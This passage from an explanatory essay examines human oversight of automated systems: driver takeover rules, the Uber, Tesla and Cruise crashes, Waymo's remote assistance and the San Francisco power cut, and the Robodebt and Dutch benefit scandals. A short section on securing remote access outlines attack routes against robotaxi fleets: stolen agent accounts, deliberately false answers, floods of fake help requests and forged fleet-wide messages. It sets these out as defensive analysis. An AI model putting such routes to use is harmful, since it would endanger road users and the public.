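The 10 seconds are the minimum time for which the takeover request must normally continue before the car may begin the fallback manoeuvre. They do not guarantee that nothing will happen in the 361 metres the car travels in that time at 130 km/h. For a problem known beforehand, such as the motorway exit where the system has to switch off, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, that is more than half a kilometre before the exit, and further still if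 the car brakes gently.

If a load falls from a lorry 150 metres ahead, the driver does not have 10 seconds to take over. The regulation requires the car to ask for help as soon as it detects the problem, and to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. Unlike a level 2 driver, the driver is therefore not the last safeguard. The main exception is a severe failure of the system or the vehicle. The car may then begin the fallback at once, but it might no longer be able to do everything the regulation normally requires, so a driver who reacts quickly could make a real difference.

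The car must also check that the driver is able to respond to a takeover request. It must ask the driver to take over if they unfasten the seat belt or leave the seat for more than a second. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, have each shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the driver is deemed unavailable, the car gives a warning, and if they don't respond within 15 seconds, it requests a takeover.

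If the car reacts as slowly as the rules allow, a driver who falls asleep immediately after passing both checks could sleep through 30 seconds of monitoring, 15 seconds of warnings and 10 seconds of requests to take over before the car starts to stop. The car would travel almost 2 kilometres in that time. This is much less alarming than a level 2 driver sleeping for the same distance, because here the car is responsible for the driving. Manufacturers may also make the car react sooner.

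### Touching the wheel and regaining control

Most drivers need less than 10 seconds to take over. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and slower with a handheld device. Some drivers take much longer, though. In a 2017 simulator experiment, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over when there was no emergency. They took from about 2 to about 26 seconds, with a median of roughly 4.5 seconds without another task and 6 with one.

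Under the UN regulation, if a driver needs 26 seconds to take over, the car will already be stopping or stationary by then. A stationary car on a motorway is itself a hazard, but the rule still provides better for drivers who respond slowly than for those who respond quickly but badly.

In a 2014 simulator experiment, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds after the handover to stabilise the car's position in its lane. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds, four times the distance it covers in the regulation's 10 seconds. Some wandering within a lane is harmless, so this does not mean that drivers are dangerous for the full 40 seconds. But a takeover time of 2.7 seconds measures only how long drivers take to begin controlling the car, not how long they take to steady it.

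ISO distinguishes the physical side of a transition (hands and feet) from the cognitive side, and notes that the end of the cognitive side is harder to observe when a driver hands control to the car. The same difficulty arises when the driver takes control back, and the UN regulation makes a reasonable attempt to address it. If a driver only takes hold of the wheel during a request to take over, the system may switch off only after confirming that they are attentive, for instance because they are looking mainly at the road. This prevents a driver from switching the system off by grabbing the wheel without looking, but a driver can look at the road for a second and still not know what is in the next lane.

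Once the driver has control, the car may not switch to another form of continuous automated driving. This prevents confusion about who is steering, but it also removes help while the driver is still readjusting to driving. Emergency braking stays on, and the regulation permits steering support that fades gradually. Given Merat's results, requiring such support seems better than permitting it, as long as the driver can easily overpower it.

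### Tempe and the moral crumple zone

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people may hold a human responsible who had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

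The death of Elaine Herzberg appears to be a clear example of a driver failing to monitor an automated car. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed her as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car to drive itself, but a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had to watch the road and intervene if necessary, much as a driver must at level 2. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked up about a second before the impact.

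According to the NTSB, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it changed the classification, it discarded the history it needed to predict her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected an imminent collision, it delayed braking for one second because Uber had programmed it to do so to avoid reacting to false alarms. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any human to respond usefully.

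Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. The cabin had a camera, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and failure to guard against their complacency.

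The legal consequences fell much more heavily on Vasquez than on Uber. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide that year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

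Elish's concept fits this outcome better than it fits Vasquez's conduct. Vasquez could control the car in the last few seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. She had no control over the braking delay, the disabled emergency system or the decision to have her work alone. She deserved some of the blame, but as the only person convicted, she carried nearly all of the criminal responsibility for a failure that Uber had made much more likely.

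### Benavides v. Tesla

The second case began in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019, when George McGee, driving a Model S on Autopilot, dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

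In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Tesla blamed the crash on "a distracted driver". It had reasons to, since McGee was not looking at the road and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Blaming the driver had worked before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides, however, was a bystander and had not agreed to supervise the car.

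In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the fatal Autopilot crash. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jurors decided that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make McGee's inattention possible. McGee had already settled with the victims, and Tesla had reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement.

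Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed. In August, a manufacturers' association backed Tesla, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). The victims' side replied that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety. In November, Tesla was still urging the appeal court to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

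Unless the appeal succeeds, this is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. McGee had more direct control than Elish's operators, and the jury gave him most of the responsibility. But his share did not shield Tesla, which owes a very large sum for decisions only it could make. The association's objection has some merit, because drivers who expect the manufacturer to pay might watch the road less carefully. That risk seems small, though, since drivers remain liable and a crash usually endangers them too.

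Much of the difference between the two outcomes comes from the type of proceeding. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage, while a prosecutor must decide separately whether to charge each person or company. Lawsuits over Tesla crashes seldom reach a jury. Fortune notes that they often end in dismissal or settlement, so one large verdict is weak evidence of how blame is usually assigned.

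Any fair division also depends on knowing who was in control. The UN regulation requires level 3 cars to carry a data recorder that can be used to reconstruct how the system and the driver interacted, and the system may not start unless the recorder works. In Fairfield, the public had to rely on a driver's statement that he was asleep. A recorder could show whether FSD was on and what warnings it gave, but investigators would still have to judge whether those warnings could have woken him in time.

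## Driverless taxis and the people who assist them remotely

Unlike a level 3 car, a driverless taxi has no driver on board to take over, so it must handle its own failures. It operates at SAE's level 4, high driving automation, which means it does all the driving within a limited area or set of conditions. If it can't continue, it must reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. It typically does this by pulling over to the kerb.

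Level 4 taxis still depend on people, who work in offices, sometimes on another continent, and each serve many cars. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had about 3,000 cars in February 2026 and about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, or roughly 43 cars per person, according to its paper *Advice, not control* (2026).

### Advising a car instead of driving it

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates over a wireless link. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice while the software goes on driving. Remote driving is much more sensitive to delay, whereas half a second hardly matters when someone is telling the car that a road is closed. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its staff abroad and 150 milliseconds for those in the United States. A remote driver has to wait for the picture to arrive and then for the command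 to travel back. With the longer delay, a car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) would cover nearly 7 metres before responding, even if the driver reacted instantly.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published seven companies' replies to the senator. In its reply, Waymo said its remote staff answer questions from the car's software, check whether the car is empty and clean, and suggest paths around obstacles. A specially trained team in the United States also handles collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing.

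Waymo's staff can't steer, brake or start driving a car remotely. The nearest thing to an exception is a tool the American team can use when a car has stopped on a fast road next to the shoulder. It prompts the car to move out of the lane at 2 mph, but Waymo wrote that it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla's staff, by contrast, can drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven replies.

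Waymo's remote staff wait in a pool until a car's software sends a request. They usually answer within seconds and then return to the pool. Between requests they are out of the loop and do not watch the cars for trouble, so the software has to detect a problem before a person can help. If it classifies a situation wrongly with high confidence, it will not send a request.

Waymo also wrote that its software can reject advice and refuses unsafe paths. This is a useful safeguard if a cyclist appears on a suggested path, because the car can detect the cyclist. The safeguard is weaker when the software relies on a person for a fact it could not establish itself.

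NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes such a case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop signs. The software sent remote staff a prompt to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. The findings are preliminary, but the car would have done better without the agent's advice. The answer counted as advice because the software controlled the steering, but it still determined what the car did.

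Markey's office asks whether this agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. It also criticises Waymo for employing about half of its remote staff in the Philippines, which the company's chief safety officer had confirmed in sworn Senate testimony. But the agent who answered "No" was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain this mistake. Distance from the scene may still have contributed. Research on remotely monitored ships found that people had more difficulty forming an accurate picture of a situation from a control room, according to the review *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025).

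### How many cars one person can serve

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a simple formula in 2003 for the number of robots that one person can handle, which they called fan-out. Applied to taxis, it is:

vehicles per person = time a vehicle runs unattended ÷ time each request takes + 1

Suppose each taxi drives for 30 minutes between requests for help, and each request takes a remote assistant one minute. While one taxi is driving, she can handle one request from each of 30 others, so she can serve 31 taxis in total. If some event makes every taxi request help after 5 minutes of driving, she can serve only 6.

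Requests may also take longer to handle in a crisis. Johnsen and Park observe in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (2025) that people can need 10 minutes to understand a critical situation and act correctly. A yes-or-no question about a traffic light should take far less time, but a collision could plausibly take that long.

| Situation | Minutes unattended | Minutes per request | Vehicles per person |
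|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| Frequent requests | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Difficult requests | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Frequent and difficult requests | 5 | 10 | 1.5 |

Now suppose requests become more frequent, so that each taxi needs help after 5 minutes of driving, but the person still has 31 taxis. Helping each taxi once takes her 31 minutes, so each one drives for 5 minutes and then spends 26 minutes waiting or being helped. If taxis stand still during those 26 minutes, about 26 of the 31 will be stationary at any moment.

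Even on an ordinary day, 31 taxis is the most one person could handle, because that figure assumes that requests never overlap. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and random handling times, a taxi would wait about four minutes on average for the person to respond. With 15 taxis, the average wait would fall to about 45 seconds. Pooling agents also helps, and Waymo sends each request to any available agent with the right training. But pooling does little when hundreds of cars have the same problem at once, because it only evens out requests that are independent of one another.

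One person for every 43 Waymo cars may be enough. If a request takes 20 seconds, then by the formula each car has to run for only 14 minutes between requests, and some of the 3,000 cars are parked at any given time. Outsiders can't check whether the cars run that long, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests doesn't matter, since its software resolves the vast majority of them before anyone answers.

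### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers. The company eventually suspended service in the area.

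In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo said that a car that makes such a request waits until somebody deals with it. This is cautious when one car waits for a few seconds, but during the power cut it left cars standing in junctions and traffic lanes.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

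SFCTA refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's filing lists only 829 cars that operated in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 p.m. The larger figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars, since *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Many cars must have stopped more than once. There was roughly one of these stoppages for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some cars were probably just stuck behind others.

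These events fit the fan-out formula but cannot test it precisely, because Waymo has not published how often its cars requested help or how long each request took. With the illustrative figures above, 829 cars would need 27 people on an ordinary day and 139 if each car requested help after 5 minutes. Even if only half of the cars were driving at once in the second case, they would need about 70 people, as many as Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later.

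The formula also doesn't account for some robotaxis blocking others, a problem that Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and that made matters worse. Answering a car's request achieves nothing if the car in front is still waiting, so staff have to free cars in the right order. A system that treats each car separately may not find that order. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, also questions whether such cars should be called "level 4". If a car would "simply pause in an active lane of traffic" while it waits for help, he considers level 3 arguably more accurate, because the car relies on a person to get it out of difficulty.

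Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate here, because Waymo had too few people to answer the cars' requests, but its software generated those requests and kept the cars waiting for answers.

Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars need not request confirmation at each dark signal. It also says that it has improved staffing for major incidents and how it prioritises problems. Informing the fleet is probably the more effective change, because it lets cars run longer unattended when requests would otherwise multiply, without extra staff. However, no person checks those crossings any more. Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and it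 has not published how often they prevented a mistake.

The changes address this event better than they address surges in general. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock around celebrations at the Golden Gate Bridge. Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reports that some ran out of battery, and that stalled robotaxis then blocked the tow trucks sent to fetch them. Remote assistants cannot move a car with an empty battery, however many of them are available.

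Waymo claims that over 127 million miles its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. None of this refutes that claim, but crash rates leave out harm to a patient whose ambulance could not get through. Those cars had stopped, but they were not in a safe state by the ISO definition, which excludes unwanted consequences.

### The Cruise collision

A driverless car can also do harm by moving to a better place to stop. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

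The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise and found that the car had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. After a side impact, the software was meant to pull out of traffic. The car had also lost track of the woman, who was by then mostly beneath it. Exponent concluded that a human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

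Remote staff had no realistic chance to prevent the dragging, because the car moved off by itself within seconds. The first video clips it sent to Cruise showed the collision but ended before the dragging, so staff who watched them could have believed they had seen the whole event. Cruise had the full video by the next morning.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to examine its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators that day. In those meetings, Cruise representatives played the video but did not mention the dragging. They intended the video to show it, but a poor internet connection interrupted playback in some meetings. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators but did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators,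 while federal prosecutors judged Cruise's conduct more harshly.

| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | October 2023 | Suspended its driverless permits |
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and extra reporting duties |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, after Cruise admitted filing a false report |

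The fines add up to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of that size. The suspension cost much more. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. All the penalties concerned what Cruise told the authorities. Cruise responded to the manoeuvre itself by recalling 950 cars and changing their software so that they would stay where they were after more kinds of collision.

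### When the safe manoeuvre is the dangerous one

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a lane may cause another crash. Cruise designed its cars to do this, but whether it was safe depended on what the car had hit, and the software got that wrong. A fallback manoeuvre is particularly prone to such errors because it begins when something has already gone wrong, possibly with the sensors or the software's interpretation of their data.

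A Waymo car behaved differently after it struck a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. The NTSB reports that it braked and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had walked away from the car and reported minor injuries. This looks like a better sequence, because the car stayed still during the seconds when it had the least information, and a person chose when to move it.

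It is unclear whether Waymo's cars always do this. Waymo said in its letter to Markey that a car is designed to pull over after it detects a collision, with or without confirmation from staff. This helps if the link to staff fails, but pulling over is safe only if the car can rule out that somebody is underneath it.

Requiring a person to confirm every such movement would have helped in the Cruise case if that person had seen enough to say no. But it would have done harm during the power cut, when cars waiting for confirmation blocked the streets. If no answer comes, a car that may have someone beneath it should stay put, even at some risk of another collision, but a car at a dark traffic signal should go through with care or park out of the way. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that a lorry whose request goes unanswered performs a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the motorway.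 That is a better default than waiting in a lane, though Aurora's lorries have not been tested by anything like the San Francisco power cut.

### Rules on remote staff

California has the most specific rules. Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 state law, AB 1777, has required companies to run a telephone line on which emergency services can reach a person within 30 seconds (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The law also lets emergency officials order companies to keep their cars out of an area, and companies have two minutes to pass the order on to their fleets.

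The 53-minute wait would clearly have violated the 30-second rule, but the rule covers only how quickly someone answers the phone. San Francisco's fire department told the city's supervisors that remote staff sometimes cannot move a car even after firefighters reach them by phone. A limit on how long a stopped car may block a road would better meet an ambulance crew's needs.

The DMV has also rewritten its regulations on automated vehicles, in what the California Assembly Transportation Committee calls the most significant update since 2018. The update includes rules for remote operation, and the police can now issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks traffic law. The CPUC, which licenses the passenger service, has also become more interested in disruptions. Its staff asked Waymo for more information about a pending request, and Waymo responded in May with procedures for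 keeping passengers safe during disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

No federal standard covers the qualifications of remote staff, the delay on their link to the cars or the number of cars each person may serve. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, uses remote guidance under an NHTSA exemption that sets conditions on training and reporting. In March 2026 Senator Markey asked the agency to investigate the whole industry and planned a bill on remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Voice's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026) covers another proposal, announced in July, that would require robotaxi companies to communicate better with emergency services.

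The UN is working on a regulation for automated driving systems that would cover driverless cars, which its rules for automated lane keeping do not. Its expert group approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle forum, which plans to vote in June. UN vehicle regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one could not bind anyone before 2027. The draft relies mainly on a safety case, a documented argument by the manufacturer that the system is safe, together with audits and monitoring in use. The safety case should state what happens when requests for remote help exceed what the available staff can handle.

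The fan-out formula suggests that a fixed maximum number of cars per person would be a poor rule. Forty cars may be too few on a quiet day and far too many during a power cut. Regulators could instead require companies to show, by simulation and drills, how long cars would wait if most of a city's fleet requested help at once, although this would be harder to enforce. Regulators would need the request rates and handling times for this. Waymo has refused to publish such figures because they are trade secrets, but that does not justify withholding them from regulators, who could receive them in confidence.

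### Securing remote access

Attackers could try to reach a driverless car through the people who advise it remotely. Waymo encrypts the connection between cars and staff, and each end has to prove its identity to the other. Staff log in with a hardware-based second factor, can use only the functions they have trained for, and may not bring personal devices onto the operations floor. Zoox uses a private wireless network, and May Mobility, another robotaxi company, blocks commands that have expired. These are the companies' own descriptions. TÜV SÜD, a German testing organisation, audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025, and Waymo says the audit included cybersecurity.

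The strongest protection is probably to give remote staff little power. Someone who stole a Waymo agent's account could not drive a car into a crowd, because the account does not control steering. At Tesla, a similar theft might let the attacker drive a car at 10 mph, depending on the other safeguards. An attacker with limited powers could still cause harm. In Austin, a wrong one-word answer sent a car past a school bus, and an attacker could give the same answer on purpose.

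An attacker might also block streets without giving any advice, by flooding the system with false requests to slow down staff's answers. Waymo's cars are meant to find a place to pull over if they lose contact with staff, but during the power cut, slow answers alone were enough to block streets. The channel that Waymo now uses to inform its fleet of power cuts makes such jams less likely, but it is also a more attractive target than any agent's account, because one forged message could change how hundreds of cars behave at junctions where the traffic lights are out.

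## Benefit decisions in Australia and the Netherlands, and who answered for them

A benefits office usually has weeks or months to correct a wrong decision, far longer than the seconds pilots had to override MCAS or the minutes Waymo's staff had to free their cars. Yet the Australian and Dutch governments let automated systems harm people for years. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme now called Robodebt, the Australian government told hundreds of thousands of people to repay welfare benefits, often without evidence that they owed anything. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013, it used a risk model that learned from data to choose some of the applications it investigated.

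Australia's Robodebt scheme was not AI. Elea Wurth, a partner at the consultancy Deloitte who studied it for the public inquiry, described it as a "relatively basic" automated system that could not learn from its mistakes, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). The scheme removed the staff who used to check for errors, while the Dutch authority kept its staff but did not give them the information they needed to check the model.

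### How an average became a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers could report earnings to the tax office as one total for the year. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, then compared the result with what the person had declared at the time.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights. Under a simplified version of the rules, people can earn A$300 a fortnight before their benefit falls, and then lose 50 cents of it for every further dollar they earn. Her earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year.

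| Each fortnight without a job | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$150 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$350 |

Over 13 fortnights, this produces a debt of A$4,550, to which the government could add a 10% penalty, even though the woman declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, points out in The Conversation that averaging is especially unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year do not match.

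People could correct the figures online, but many never did. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), only about 40% of people made contact during the 2015 trials. Some had moved since they last claimed. Others logged on and confirmed the yearly total, which was correct, but were not warned that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

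### The checks that staff used to make

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Each year, staff picked the roughly 20,000 files in which an overpayment looked most likely and the discrepancy was largest. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained unexplained, required the employer to provide pay details. In the example above, the employer would have confirmed when the woman left, and the officer would have closed the case.

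Under Robodebt, a discrepancy was enough to create a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. Some recipients had to find five-year-old payslips, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to make people respond online. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files its officers used to review in a year.

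The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. It had identified 866,857 discrepancies for the first three financial years, which would have taken officers about 43 years to review at the old rate. But the inquiry pointed out that the old reviews had probably recovered most of the money, because officers chose the largest discrepancies. Leaving the smaller ones alone would have been a reasonable alternative to automating the reviews.

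The inquiry was a Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. In July 2023 it called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". By then the government had refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.75 billion. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) names two young men who took their own lives after receiving Robodebt notices.

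### The Dutch model and its reviewers

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and calculates the exact amount later, so even honest parents may have to repay something. The tax authority's risk model scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, and officials reviewed those with high scores by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority suspended payments as soon as the model selected an application, before anybody had looked at the parents' file.

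The model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to applicants without it. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the tax authority used nationality data in a scheme that served about 583,000 households. It judged some of this use unlawful and discriminatory and imposed a €2.75 million fine in 2021. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reports that the tax authority had also kept and used data on Dutch people's second nationalities that it should have deleted in January 2014. The junior finance minister told parliament that the government accepted the investigation's conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

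The officials who reviewed the files could not see what information a score was based on, so they could not tell whether a high score reflected an implausible number of childcare hours or a mother's Moroccan passport. If the screen had shown that citizenship raised the score, some reviewers might have objected.

Clearing a file helped that family but did not correct the model. Reviewers also saw a misleading sample of applications. Suppose one application in ten contains a small error, regardless of the applicant's citizenship, and the model selects 300 applications from foreign citizens and 100 from Dutch citizens. Careful reviewers will find 30 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. Three-quarters of the errors they find come from foreign citizens, so selecting more of their applications appears justified, even though both groups make errors equally often. Reviewers who see mainly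 selected files cannot easily notice this problem without also checking a random sample of the other applications.

### When a small error cost everything

Reviewers also applied harsh rules. The tax authority could reclaim the entire benefit if a signature was missing or if parents paid their own share of the costs late or only in part. The poorest families could receive up to 96% of their childcare costs. If a year of childcare cost €12,000, such a family would receive €11,520 and pay the remaining €480. If the parents paid only €300 of their share, the authority could demand all €11,520 back over the missing €180.

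Once an official had labelled these parents as fraudsters, those who owed more than €3,000 were automatically found to have acted with intent or gross negligence, and could no longer repay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, the authority also had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods. This gave it a reason to keep collecting even when the accusations were weak.

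The model was therefore only part of the problem, as Amnesty International acknowledges. Many families came under suspicion in other ways, such as when whole childcare agencies were investigated. In December 2020 the parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and it criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. Better explanations of the scores might have protected some families from unfair selection, but they would not have spared families from having to repay thousands of euros over a minor mistake.

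The two cases call for different remedies. In Australia, officers with their old powers and enough time could have caught most of the false debts. In the Netherlands, adding reviewers would have helped little unless they also had the reasons for the scores, a way to report faults in the model, and rules that let them respond proportionately to small errors.

### Who could have intervened

Australian clerks could sometimes help people who managed to reach them, but they had instructions to send callers back to the website and could not change the averaging rule. Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official list of recommendations, calls for the benefits agency to consult frontline staff about new programmes and respond to their feedback. This is sensible because clerks who answer complaints are likely to notice recurring mistakes, but it can only work if managers are willing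 to listen.

Senior managers had plenty of warning about Robodebt and could have stopped it. The table draws on the inquiry's overview in Tasmanian Times and on the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation of six people involved.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging may not comply with the law | The proposal sent to Cabinet omits averaging and says that no new law is needed |
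| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists and welfare groups describe false debts | The department pauses the online system to improve it, then restarts it |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asks about legality | Officials give him a false explanation, and he publicly accepts the scheme's rules |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice finds averaging unlawful | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
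| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The government ends the practice in November |

Almost five years passed between the first warning and the end of the practice. The pause in January 2017 shows that managers could stop the system. They used the pause to fix the website and the letters but left the averaging in place.

Ministers could have stopped the scheme too. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, approved its further development in February 2015 after receiving a briefing that the law would have to change. Cabinet approved the scheme the next month without being told about averaging. By early 2017, even ministers who had not known about the legal problem in 2015 could read about the false debts in the newspapers, but the responsible ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics.

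The whole Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, although Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister and also led the next government. The resignation was a form of accountability, but it came years too late to be a useful intervention.

Australians could appeal to a tribunal, and some won because its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's debts but continued to use averaging for everybody else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. The court formally declared that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt only in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato.

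Dutch parents had even less information for contesting a decision. They often asked what was wrong with their applications and received no answer, so they could not know what to disprove. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court also accepted the all-or-nothing recovery of benefits, so a parent could lose even a final appeal over a missing signature.

### Meaningful human control

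Somebody was in charge at every stage of both affairs, which raises the question of what it takes for people to be in control. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a report on autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
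- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

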